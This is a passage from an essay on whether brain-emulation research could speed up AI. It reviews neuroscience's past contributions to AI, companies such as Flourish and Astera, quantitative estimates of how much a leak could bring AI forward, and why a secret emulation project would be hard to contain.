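where x is the neuron's state and τ is its time constant without input. The network computes f from its inputs. It acts like the conductance of a synapse, and A acts like the synapse's reversal potential. Collecting the terms in x gives an effective time constant of τ/(1 + τf). If τ is one second, the neuron responds over one second when f is 0 and over a quarter of a second when f is 3. The inputs therefore control how fast the neuron reacts as well as what it reacts to.

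Biology clearly shaped that design, since the equation is a simplified description of a synapse acting on a membrane. Its influence is much harder to find in the company's later products. Liquid's LFM2 language models, released in July 2025, have 16 blocks. Six use attention, the main mechanism of transformers. The other ten use short convolutions with gates, which let the input control how much of a signal passes. The company relates this design to its earlier liquid networks, but gates have been common in machine learning since the LSTM of 1997. Liquid also chose the mix of blocks through an automated search for models that run well on phones and laptops.

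Investors valued Liquid at more than $2 billion in December 2024, so research on a worm led to a substantial AI company. But a developer could have designed LFM2 without knowing anything about worms. The founders' experience building small, efficient networks probably contributed more to the product than any fact about worms.

### Knowing that something works

In 1940 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber used the term "stimulus diffusion" for cases in which people adopt the idea of a thing without learning how to make it. Europeans, for example, imported Chinese porcelain for centuries without knowing how to make it. Because they knew it was possible, they kept looking for a method, and in the early 1700s a group in Saxony found its own. Kroeber also discussed Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who could not read English but had seen that marks on paper could represent speech. Sequoyah invented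 a writing system for Cherokee in which each sign stands for a syllable.

Something similar may have happened with AI models that reason at length before they answer. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1 and showed that its scores rose with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but withheld the details of its training. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, and published its method. OpenAI's announcement can explain only part of DeepSeek's success, because DeepSeek had described a key part of that method seven months before o1 appeared.

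News that an approach works matters most when people have avoided that line of research because they doubted it would succeed. Suppose a company could spend $100 million looking for a brain-like learning rule that would be worth $1 billion. If its managers put the chance of success at 2 per cent, they would expect to lose $80 million on average, so they would not start. If a rival's demonstration raised their estimate to 30 per cent, they would expect to gain $200 million on average.

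An emulation project could have this effect even if it kept its learning rule secret. If it publicly demonstrated a piece of simulated cortex that learned new skills without forgetting old ones, developers would know that such a rule exists. If the project also mentioned that the rule uses only signals available at each synapse, developers would not have to test many other rules. inait could set off the same kind of search if its products worked well.

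### Flourish

Flourish, the company looking for the brain's "core algorithm", is set up to use all of these channels. Reardon founded it in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported the fundraising in April. In June, SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) summarised a Wired report that the company had raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Bezos.

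The other co-founders brought experience from public research. A Citybiz article reprinted on Simplify's *Flourish AI* page names them as the investment firm Catalio and the brothers Jacob and Joshua Vogelstein. Jacob conceived and led MICrONS before he co-founded Catalio, and another Catalio co-founder told Citybiz that the concept for Flourish came from that programme. Rivals can't get his experience of running the programme by downloading its data. Joshua is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Catalio Capital's page *Joshua T. Vogelstein, Ph.D* lists him as a co-founder of the Open Connectome Project, which put brain-mapping data online for anyone to use.

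Hoodline's *Bezos Bets Big on Secretive SoHo Lab Chasing 50-Watt AI Brain* (2026) reports that Flourish had hired about two dozen neuroscientists and AI researchers by the end of March. The company plans a laboratory with electron microscopes, where cortical columns will be one of the main subjects. Reardon wants an artificial brain that runs on 50 watts or less, and the company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. In the nearer term, it hopes to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices.

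The Next Web noted in the spring of 2026 that Flourish had not demonstrated a working model, a benchmark or a product, and there was still no public sign of any of these in December. The closest published work is an earlier paper co-written by both Vogelsteins, *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built an artificial network using the wiring of a fly larva's brain, which has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. They kept these connections fixed and trained only the input and output stages. The network recognised handwritten digits with 98 per cent accuracy, against 97 per cent for a network whose fixed connections were random. On small colour photographs, it scored 58 per cent against the random network's 52.

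The same wiring also seemed good at chess puzzles, but that result is hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues placed a trained network in front of the larva's wiring to process the board. One version of this network also received the legal moves and the pieces they would capture. The best score, 91.7 per cent, came from adding a conventional search through possible moves, which the comparison transformer lacked. The chess tests also did not include random wiring in place of the larva's, so they do not show that the biology helped.

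Flourish can matter for spillover even if it has found nothing yet. Most AI companies could read a new paper on cortical learning but could not repeat the experiments. A company such as Flourish, with neuroscientists, microscopes and machine-learning engineers, could check a surprising result, measure whatever the paper left out and test the improved version in an artificial neural network. It would also have a commercial reason to keep its findings secret.

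### Astera Neuro

Astera Neuro, the neuroscience programme of the non-profit Astera Institute, plans to make its results freely available. Jed McCaleb co-founded the institute in 2020. In *Neuroscientist Doris Tsao joins Astera to lead its new neuroscience program* (2025), the institute promises more than $600 million over ten years. Tsao is known for working out how neurons in the monkey brain represent faces. The programme will record from large numbers of neurons, then stimulate them in chosen patterns to test whether the brain represents the world by combining basic elements.

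The institute also has a team trying to build AGI, and Astera Institute's *Program Update* describes the two programmes as tightly integrated. The AGI team's leader, Dileep George, has worked between neuroscience and industry before. According to the Astera Institute, he co-founded Numenta, which developed a theory of the cortex, and then Vicarious, which built brain-inspired vision models and was later bought by Alphabet. In 2017 George and colleagues published one of these models, which used feedback and sideways connections like those in visual cortex. It could read the distorted letters that websites use to block bots, and needed far less training data than the convolutional networks of the time. The biologically inspired design helped with that task but did not replace ordinary networks.

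Astera Institute's recruitment notice *Chief Operations Officer (COO)* mentions hiring from OpenAI and the brain-implant company Neuralink. It also mentions plans to grow from about 20 people to more than 100. So people are moving from AI companies into neuroscience as well as the reverse.

Astera Institute's *Neuro* commits the programme to sharing its results, data, code, methods and technology as they come. Astera will publish outside traditional journals and wants to put its findings in forms that AI systems can use more easily. An AI company could receive a result almost as soon as Astera's own AGI team does. By December 2026, though, Astera had mainly published plans and hypotheses, and it had not announced an AI system built on Tsao's new recordings. Its programme is more likely to reveal how the brain represents objects than how individual synapses change.

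### China's brain and AI programme

Chinese state policy links brain research to AI. In *China’s “New Generation” AI-Brain Project*, Hannas and Chang (2021) trace this policy through official plans. In 2016 the government approved a 15-year brain project that gave priority to brain-inspired AI, and President Xi Jinping publicly endorsed connectomics as a guide to intelligent technology. The national AI plan of 2017 called for major breakthroughs in brain-inspired intelligence. Hannas and Chang found 30 institutes that worked mainly on brain-inspired AI, brain mapping or brain-computer interfaces.

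Several of these institutes seem well placed to absorb new results. The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo's centre in Shanghai hosts a research park that received a budget of $1.5 billion in 2018 and was promised $2.85 billion more in 2020. Its scientists can experiment on cloned monkeys, which are closer to humans than mice are and vary less than ordinary monkeys. A national laboratory set up in Hefei in 2017 included China's major AI companies and Microsoft Research Asia from the start.

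Hannas and Chang also argue that China is unusually good at adapting technology from abroad, by legal and illegal means. Most emulation results would not require illegal means. They note that "theory cannot be embargoed", and a Chinese laboratory can download an open brain map as easily as an American one. Their figures date from 2021, and they were writing for an American military journal about a foreign threat, so they had little reason to play down the programme's prospects. They report that 74 per cent of the Chinese AI scientists in one survey thought brain-inspired AI would lead to general AI, which is a measure of confidence in the approach rather than of progress.

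Chinese teams have since produced the two human-scale simulations described earlier, neither of which can learn. SpikingBrain, presented in September 2025 by Guoqi Li, Bo Xu and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, is closer to commercial AI. It is a pair of language models that convert some of their internal signals into spikes. On inputs of four million tokens (words or pieces of words), the smaller model began answering more than 100 times as fast as a standard transformer.

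Little of SpikingBrain came from detailed measurements of a brain. The team retrained Qwen, an existing open language model from Alibaba. Most of the gain in speed on long texts came from replacing the usual attention mechanism with versions that need less computation, which machine-learning researchers had already developed. The spikes could save energy, but mainly on specialised chips. By the end of 2026, China had shown that it could fund and organise this kind of work on a large scale, but not that copying the brain's mechanisms gave its AI developers an advantage.

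### From a preprint to a trained model

No cortical learning rule has yet gone from an experiment into a leading AI system, but it is possible to sketch how one might. Suppose a university laboratory posts a preprint, a paper that has not yet been through peer review, with a rule that correctly predicts how synapses change in living mice:

Δw = η M(t) e(t), where e(t+1) = κ e(t) + x(t) d(t).

Here x is the activity of the sending neuron and d is a signal in the receiving neuron's dendrite. Their product leaves a trace, e, at the synapse, and κ sets how slowly the trace fades. The synaptic strength w changes only when a brain-wide chemical signal, M, arrives, and the constant η sets the size of the change. Existing candidates for such rules have this general form, and the hard part for the laboratory would be finding and proving what d represents.

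The laboratory also releases its code and recordings. The table gives rough guesses about what happens next at a large AI company that decides to try the rule.

| Step | Time with AI agents | Most likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code and reproduce the main results | Hours to two days | Missing constants or data |
| Test the rule in small networks against backpropagation | One to two weeks | Nobody knows when M should arrive |
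| Rewrite it to run efficiently on GPUs | One to four weeks | Memory for the traces |
| Train a series of larger models | One to three months | The advantage shrinks with size |
| Train a full-size model | Two to four months | Computing time |
| Test and release it | One to three months | Unexpected behaviour |

The whole process would take roughly 5 to 12 months. AI agents save the most time in the first three rows, which are mostly reading, programming and running small experiments. A few human researchers might need three to nine months for those steps, while agents that can finish a day's programming on their own could try dozens of variations at once. Agents save much less time in the last three rows, because a large training run takes months however quickly someone wrote the program.

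Some problems would require the agents to invent new methods as well as write code. A network with 10 billion weights takes up about 20 gigabytes if each weight uses two bytes, and a trace for every weight would take up another 20. Developers usually train on many texts at once. If each of 1,000 texts needed its own traces, the traces would take up 20 terabytes, the entire memory of 250 H100s. The agents would have to find an approximation that used less memory and still learned well.

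The company would also have to decide what triggers M, which the steering subsystem partly determines in an animal. The company would probably trigger M whenever the network did well on a task the company cared about, such as writing a program that passes its tests.

Peer review would not delay any of this. Bernstein Network's *From brains to AI* (2026) announced the journal publication of a theory of how cortical neurons could learn patterns in time, such as speech, from local signals. The preprint had by then been public for almost two years, since March 2024. A company working to the timetable above could have trained and released a model based on the theory before the journal version appeared. None is known to have done so, probably because the theory had not been confirmed in living brains and had not outperformed backpropagation on large tasks.

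## How much AI progress a leak could cause

Results from emulation research could have very little effect on AI progress even if they reached every AI company. The effect depends on how much developers gain from knowing how the brain works, and the best evidence for that is how much they have gained from it so far.

### What AI owes to neuroscience

In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis and three colleagues at DeepMind, which he co-founded, argue that neuroscience has contributed a great deal to AI. They begin with 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of very simple artificial neurons could compute logical functions. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described a network that could learn from feedback. They trace reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to research on how animals learn. They argue that neuroscience also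 contributed to later methods, including convolutional networks and attention.

Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, reviewed the same history and concluded that the brain only loosely inspired AI researchers. He thinks ideas mostly travelled from AI to neuroscience. Even the artificial neurons of 1943 were a poor model of real ones. Matthew Cobb, a historian of science, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the original framework was "complete rubbish" as a description of how nervous systems are wired.

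Convolutional networks are the usual example of an idea AI has successfully borrowed from biology, but they depend on an assumption that the biology contradicts. All the units in one layer detect the same pattern in different places, so they can share one set of weights. The cells that Hubel and Wiesel recorded in cats, however, differed in shape, and the patches of the visual field they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across.

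Gershman points out that this unrealistic assumption, weight sharing, mattered greatly in practice. For example, a 5 × 5 pixel filter sliding over a 28 × 28 pixel image fits in 24 × 24 = 576 positions. If all positions share the same weights, the network has 25 numbers to learn instead of 576 × 25 = 14,400.

The disputed case in reinforcement learning is temporal-difference learning, a method for predicting rewards. After moving from situation s to situation s′, the program corrects its prediction V(s):

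V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)].

Here r is any reward received on the way, α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose an animal already expects food worth 1 when it hears a bell, and a light now comes on just before the bell. If α is 0.5, γ is 1, and the bell's value stays at 1, the light's value rises from 0 to 0.5 after one trial and to 0.75 after two, although the light itself brings no food. Real animals also learn this way, and Hassabis and colleagues consider the effect particularly relevant to the method's origin.

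Gershman objects that if the animal data had been enough to suggest temporal-difference learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto should have found it by 1981. They published models of animal conditioning in 1981 and 1990, using largely the same experimental results, but only the 1990 model used the method. Sutton had worked it out in the meantime by analysing the problem that a learning machine has to solve. The best-known biological evidence, that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicted reward, came in 1997.

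Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017), in *AI and Neuroscience*, give experience replay as an example of neuroscience contributing to AI. Rats that have run through a maze repeat the same sequence of brain activity while they rest. DeepMind's Atari-playing program similarly stored some of its past experience and learned from it again. Neuroscience may have encouraged DeepMind to use the method, but Long-Ji Lin was already using it in machine learning in 1992, and the main theory of memory that Hassabis and colleagues credit dates from 1995.

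djbinder's April 2026 post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* sorts 20 major advances by how much they owed to neuroscience.

| Influence of neuroscience | Number | Advances |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | Neural networks (1958), convolutional networks (1989) |
| Weak | 5 | Temporal-difference learning (1988), recurrent networks (1990), experience replay (1992), rectified linear units (2011), attention (2014) |
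| None | 13 | Backpropagation (1986), dropout (2012), the Adam optimiser (2014), transformers (2017), scaling laws (2020) and eight others |

Adam is a widely used method for adjusting weights during training, and scaling laws predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power.

Some of these labels are debatable. Dropout, for instance, switches off random units during training so that a network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Hassabis and colleagues say the randomness of real neurons inspired it, while the best-known paper on dropout, from 2014, compares it to the mixing of genes in sexual reproduction. Attention, the mechanism transformers are built around, is harder to label. Hassabis and colleagues link it to the way an animal concentrates on one part of a scene at a time, but a transformer compares all parts of a text at once.

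Classifying a few items differently would not change the trend. The two items that drew strongly on neuroscience are more than 35 years old, and nothing on the list after 2014 drew on it at all. The methods behind today's language models came almost entirely from engineering and mathematics, so Gershman's interpretation fits the recent record better.

AI's older debts to neuroscience are also weak evidence about emulation in particular. Hassabis and colleagues want the brain's algorithms, consider its physical details less relevant, and contrast their approach with Blue Brain's. The history they recount therefore gives more reason to worry about someone discovering how the cortex learns than about detailed copies of tissue. Gershman adds that researchers can't simply read principles off data, because they need a theory before they know what to look for.

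### One day for $100 million

The same essay includes the only published attempt to quantify the effect. An appendix estimates how much sooner advanced AI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation research. According to djbinder, the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices.

The calculation multiplies two quantities, the first of which is neuroscience's share of AI progress. From the historical record, djbinder estimates this share at 20 per cent on a generous count of the whole period, about 5 per cent over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. Spending suggests a similar figure. The world spends $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development and $2–4 billion on neuroscience concerned with how the brain computes, or about 2 per cent as much. If neuroscience contributed far more than that, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not funding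 more of it. djbinder settles on an average of 3 per cent but thinks the most likely value is zero.

The argument from spending is weaker than the argument from history, because a company might spend almost nothing on neuroscience even if the results were valuable. It gains little by paying for research that its rivals can read for free, and it may avoid research that would take decades to pay off.

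The other quantity is the share of relevant neuroscience that $100 million would fund. For this step, the essay estimates spending on that neuroscience at $1–2 billion a year, so $100 million would fund 5 to 10 per cent of a year's work.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of one year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
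| Product, as a share of a year | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
| AI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The essay labels the last row "per year of AI timeline", which suggests that the effect would be ten times as large if advanced AI were ten years away. Its own algebra shows otherwise. Let T be the number of years until advanced AI, F neuroscience's share of progress, S yearly spending on relevant neuroscience and I the investment. Neuroscience contributes F × T years' worth of progress over the whole period, and the investment pays for I/(S × T) of that neuroscience. The acceleration is

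F × T × I/(S × T) = F × I/S,

and T cancels. If advanced AI is 5 years away, neuroscience contributes 0.15 years of progress and $100 million buys 1.4 per cent of it. If it is 20 years away, neuroscience contributes 0.6 years and $100 million buys 0.35 per cent. Both come to 0.0021 years, or 0.8 days in total. The label would be correct only if someone spent $100 million every year.

The result does not depend much on the spending figure. If relevant neuroscience costs $3 billion a year, the middle of the range the essay uses for its comparison with AI spending, the central estimate falls to about 0.4 days. If it costs only $0.5 billion, the essay's figure for all basic neuroscience, taken from the 2025 survey, the estimate rises to 2.2 days.

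But the one-day estimate is for a $100 million grant. By the essay's formula, a project that cost $10 billion, the 2025 survey's minimum for a human emulation, would bring advanced AI forward by about 77 days in the central case. The real figure might be lower because the field is too small to spend that much money well. Even so, the one-day estimate does not show that a full emulation project would be harmless.

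### Recalculating for a breakthrough

The essay also considers the possibility that AI lacks some fundamental idea and that neuroscience is the quickest way to find it. Neuroscience would then help AI in one large step rather than a little every year. The essay assumes a 20 per cent chance per decade of such a discovery, which would bring AI forward by five years. The expected gain is 0.2 × 5 = 1 year per decade, which raises neuroscience's share from 3 to 10 per cent. With the same 7 per cent for the investment, $100 million brings AI forward by 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.007 years, or 2.6 days.

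The 2.6 days are an expected value, reflecting a very small chance of a very large effect. Relevant neuroscience costs about $1.4 billion a year, or $14 billion a decade, so $100 million pays for 0.7 per cent of a decade's research. It therefore accounts for 0.7 per cent of the 20 per cent chance of a five-year gain, which is about one chance in 700.

By this formula, a $100 million grant would speed up AI progress by only 26 days, or 7 per cent of a year, even if all AI progress came from neuroscience. For a speedup of months, the project would have to be much more likely than average neuroscience to make the discovery. The next table shows how much more likely it would have to be.

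| Chance that the project supplies the missing idea | Expected effect if the idea is worth 1 year | Expected effect if it is worth 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14% (the average for $100 million) | 0.5 days | 2.6 days |
| 1% | 4 days | 18 days |
| 5% | 18 days | 3 months |
| 20% | 2.4 months | 1 year |

If success would bring a five-year gain, a project needs a 5 per cent chance of success to have an expected effect of three months. That is 35 times the average chance, but it is not absurd for a project aimed directly at the brain's update rules. Most relevant neuroscience is about something else, and djbinder says that almost nobody is working on a serious programme to find those rules. However, djbinder also considers such a programme the investment least likely to succeed. There is no good reason to give an ordinary mapping project a 5 per cent chance, because a map shows so little about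 learning.

A gain of five years is also probably too high for most leaks. It is calculated as if nobody else would ever find the idea, but other people are looking for it. If Flourish or a university laboratory would have made the same discovery two years later, the leak can bring AI forward by two years at most.

### A project close to success

Benson-Tilsen argues that little has transferred so far because brain emulation is hard and neuroscience has not advanced far enough to give AI developers much to use. A project close to a true emulation would have discovered much more, so its effect on AI progress could be far above the historical average.

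He and djbinder could both be right if, for example, 999 of 1,000 projects costing $100 million each gave AI developers nothing, and one discovered how the cortex learns and brought advanced AI forward by two years. The average effect would be 730 days divided by 1,000, or about 0.7 days per project, almost exactly the essay's central estimate. That average is the relevant figure for a funder choosing among proposals, but someone deciding whether the one successful project should publish its results would have to consider the full two years.

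The estimate should therefore change as a project makes progress. Suppose the team finds a way to follow thousands of synapses in a mouse while it learns, and its chance of reaching the two-year discovery rises from one in 1,000 to one in 50. The expected effect is then about 15 days of AI progress. If the team then finds a rule that predicts most of how those synapses change, and the chance rises to one in three, the expected effect becomes eight months. These chances are invented, but they illustrate why an estimate made before a project's first grant is a poor guide when deciding on its last.

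If past transfer is no guide to a project near success, as Benson-Tilsen replies, then there is no historical evidence for a large effect on AI progress either. The main remaining reason to expect one is that human brains are powerful and a true emulation would have to contain whatever makes them so. That is a serious argument, but it does not show how much of that power today's AI still lacks.

The trend is also a problem for his argument. Neuroscience has far more data than it had in 1989, yet its influence on AI has shrunk. There may be little useful knowledge to find, or it may come late, as his argument requires. But the later it comes, the shorter the gap between the first dangerous leak and a finished emulation.

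### How fast AI advances without help from the brain

The dispute about leaks comes partly from disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive. In the essay, djbinder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Byrnes thinks it is somewhat more likely than not to arrive within 20 years. Benson-Tilsen thinks it will more likely take longer than that, though he says his numbers are not very considered.

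The effect of a single leaked discovery depends heavily on its date. The essay's formula leaves the date out because it spreads neuroscience's help evenly over time. Suppose an emulation project publishes the cortex's learning rule in 2036 and developers need a year to build it into a large model. If they would have built AGI in 2032 without the rule, the leak has no effect on when AGI arrives. If they would otherwise have needed until 2045, the leak could bring AGI forward by as much as eight years.

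Fast progress in AI makes a leak less important. AI developers can use their own systems to search for better learning algorithms, and those systems can read existing papers on the cortex and easily test the ideas in them. This might bring more ideas from neuroscience as a whole into AI, but most of them would come from work that is already public, so a new leak would add less.

A stall in AI progress would have the opposite effect, provided the brain could supply the missing capability. The best candidate for such a capability is continual learning. Musser (2024), in *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, noted that language models could not keep learning in an open-ended way after training. Developers have since partly worked around this by letting models keep notes and search through documents, without changing their weights. If such methods stopped improving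 and no alternative worked, the brain would be the only system known to learn continually.

Suppose developers would need six years to get past the obstacle alone, but a leak gave them a rule they could use after two. Advanced AI would then arrive four years sooner. Even a 5 per cent chance of such a leak would bring the expected arrival forward by 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. Without any change in government policy, spillover would matter most in this situation. Such an obstacle looked less likely at the end of 2026 than a few years earlier, because AI systems were still improving quickly.

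A leak would help AI developers less if they were limited by energy than if they were limited by AI's failure to learn continually. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* lists energy efficiency among the brain's lessons for AI, and a brain runs on only about 20 watts, but an emulation on today's chips would use far more. By djbinder's central estimate, a human emulation needs about 20,000 H100s. Each draws up to 700 watts, so the emulation would use up to about 14 megawatts, or 700,000 times as much power as a brain. To save energy, developers would have to find a simpler principle in the emulation or build different chips, which take years to design and manufacture.

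A leak would save more time during a pause in AI development, even if it added the same amount of progress. Suppose AI normally advances by 100 units a year, of which neuroscience contributes 3. On the essay's central figures, $100 million of emulation research adds 0.21 units, which saves 0.0021 years, or less than a day. Suppose a pause then cuts all other AI research to a tenth of its usual pace but leaves neuroscience alone. Progress falls to 9.7 + 3 = 12.7 units a year, so the same 0.21 units save about 0.017 years, or six days. If other AI research stopped completely, they would save 26 days. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $10 billion project would save more than a year and a half during the partial pause.

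This calculation assumes that developers could use the results during the pause. If the pause allowed small experiments but no large training runs, developers could test a leaked learning rule but could not build a powerful system with it. They would have the learning rule ready when the pause ended, and AI might then advance much faster than it had before. A government that planned to use the pause for safety research would have to count that acceleration as a harm, along with any risk that someone violated the pause.

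## Why such a project is hard to contain

Spillover happens only if results leave the laboratory, so one proposed remedy is a single large, well-funded project that would publish nothing until it had a working emulation of a human brain. If it succeeded, AI developers would learn nothing useful from it until the emulation existed. If it failed, it would disband, and its staff would keep what they had learned to themselves.

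Benson-Tilsen considers this plan somewhat implausible. He thinks a true human emulation would be by far the most complex thing people have ever built, and that a project on that scale would run into too many practical difficulties to stay contained. He also doubts that dangerous research is safe when well-meaning people do it.

The project would have to recruit from a very open field. Schons describes a few hundred researchers, most of them in separate academic laboratories. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a two-day meeting near Oxford of about thirty people, including one from OpenAI. Anyone can watch the talks online. The workshop summary mentions the concern that the neuroscience behind emulation might speed up AI without making it safer, but reports no consensus on it. Participants voted to give the top grant, $3,000, to a survey comparing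 scanning methods. Sandberg did urge them to think about security early.

### What a human scan would take

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* roughly estimates the labour needed to scan one human brain in a year by expansion microscopy. Technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block would take four or five days to embed in gel, expand, stain and image. Most of that time is waiting, but each block would need 1.5 hours of hands-on work, or 2.5 with several rounds of staining. That adds up to 1.8 to 3 million hours, or 900 to 1,500 people working full time that year. The essay allows for 1,000 to 2,000.

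The project would also need about 16,000 microscopes of a kind nobody has built yet. The parts would cost $0.8–1.6 billion, and assembling them would take another 500 to 2,000 workers. Total staff would peak at 1,500 to 4,000. All of these numbers would rise or fall in proportion to the speed of the scan.

| Length of scan | Microscopes | Laboratory workers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 64,000 | 4,000–8,000 |
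| 1 year | 16,000 | 1,000–2,000 |
| 10 years | 1,600 | 100–200 |

The swollen tissue would need far less space than the 10 to 20 rooms the essay allows for it. The essay assumes that each block expands to 16 centimetres across, but a one-millimetre block that grows 16-fold is only 1.6 centimetres across, so the 6,500 or so blocks in preparation at any time would fill about 27 litres. The microscopes would need much more room. At four square metres each, 16,000 of them would cover 64,000 square metres, about nine football pitches.

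A cheaper method would make the project easier to hide. At the 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome suggested that a team could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for less than $100 million, compared with the essay's figure of about $4 billion. McIntyre's figure looks far too low, since Schons hopes to map a mouse brain for $100 million, and a human brain is about 2,400 times larger.

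All these figures are for a single scan. Before risking a human brain, the project would have to scan and emulate animals, probably for years, and it would need modellers as well as technicians throughout.

### Where secrets would escape

Suppliers would be among the first outsiders to notice the project. Manufacturers worldwide make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so an order for 16,000 would equal roughly 40 years' output. Laser and camera makers would know that someone was planning an enormous scan. Their rivals and customers would know whose employees to approach, although the makers themselves would not learn how the cortex works.

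Recruitment would be just as visible. The field is so small that the project would have to hire a large share of it, and other researchers would notice when those people stopped publishing. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission. He inferred that fission researchers there were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

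The risk from insiders grows with both the size of the project and its length. Suppose N people know something that would help AI developers, and each has a chance r of leaking it in any given year. Over T years, the chance that it gets out is

1 − e^(−rNT).

The table shows this for a six-year project. The leak rates are guesses.

| People who know | r = 1 in 100,000 | r = 1 in 10,000 | r = 1 in 1,000 |
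|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 200 | 1.2% | 11% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 70% | Over 99.9% |

Only the product of N and T matters, so a ten-year scan with a tenth of the staff would be no safer than a one-year scan. The worst column is plausible. At least four Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, among a few thousand staff in little more than two years, or very roughly one spy per thousand person-years.

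Technicians who stain tissue do not need to know the rules for how synapses change, but the people who build the emulation, make it run efficiently and diagnose its errors all do. The risk might be acceptable if only 20 people knew these rules, but even a project that told as few people as possible would probably have to tell closer to 200.

Knowledge can also leak without spies when people change jobs. California, where many AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Someone who took no files could still remember which approaches had failed.

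The most useful secrets are the easiest to steal because they take up the least space. By the essay's estimate, the images from a human scan would fill about 10 exabytes even after heavy compression, too much for anyone to carry out of the building. The finished wiring map would take up a few petabytes. If it were three, and the project limited its outgoing internet connection to 100 megabits a second, a thief would need more than seven years to send the whole map. Sending the map of an average cubic millimetre would take about three minutes, and a learning rule might fit in an email.

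Secrecy also makes the science harder. Benson-Tilsen sees a parallel in AI safety research, where he thinks researchers who shared their ideas about how intelligence works also helped AI developers, while those who kept to themselves were too isolated to solve the problem. Researchers in a closed emulation project could read other groups' papers, but no other laboratory could test their claims. They could bring in outside critics, but each one would be another person who could leak the work.

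Containment would be hardest if the project failed, which is the more likely outcome. Hundreds of people with rare skills would need work, and AI companies would be natural employers. Creditors might also want to sell whatever the project had produced. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the assets for sale included its customers' genetic data. A funder could require the project to destroy its files, but staff who knew a learning rule would still remember it.

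### Secret projects of the past

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of a huge secret project that worked. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak. General Leslie Groves had workers told only what their own jobs required, and most never knew they were working on a bomb. The project stayed secret from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before its first test.

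Restricting what Manhattan Project workers knew also caused trouble. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were storing material in ways that could have started a nuclear chain reaction, because nobody had told them of the danger. Los Alamos had to insist on explaining it to them. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, let scientists there discuss problems across divisions because he thought they could not design a bomb otherwise. That policy gave Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, his access. An emulation project would face the same choice between restricting information and sharing it, since people modelling neurons, synapses and chemical signals have to know how their parts fit together.

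In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that building a bomb depends on skills and judgement that documents do not convey. They interviewed American weapons designers, who had learned much of their trade by working alongside experienced colleagues. The Soviet Union started with knowledge of the Los Alamos design from spies, and Britain with knowledge from scientists who had worked there. The Soviet crash programme still took four years from August 1945 to its first test, and the British took almost six from their decision to build a bomb in January 1947, while the Americans had needed about three. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that the skill could largely disappear if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough.

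This is some reassurance about scanning, which relies heavily on hands-on skill, but much less about update rules. The Soviet and British programmes also had to produce plutonium, which accounts for much of their delay, while an AI company already has the processors and programmers to test a rule. Wartime conditions also helped the Manhattan Project keep its secrets. Its staff mostly believed in the cause, censors read the mail at Los Alamos, and the work took three years. An emulation project might have to keep its secrets for a decade or more in peacetime, while AI companies offered its staff very high salaries.

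Britain's wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park kept its secrets better. It had about 9,000 staff by 1945, yet most of the public learned about their work only in 1974. Even so, John Cairncross, who worked there, gave decoded German messages to the Soviet Union during the war.

The closest precedent for trying to keep a cortical learning rule secret may be a British encryption method. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a way to encrypt messages without a shared secret key. GCHQ kept it hidden until 1997, but three researchers at MIT found essentially the same method in 1977, and it became famous as RSA. GCHQ's secrecy therefore kept the idea from the public for only four years. A closed emulation project with perfect security would have the same problem, because others are also looking for the brain's learning rules.

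### The case for openness

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. They asked whether brain emulation could be catastrophic and what policy could do about it, and concluded that much depends on the order in which the necessary technologies arrive.

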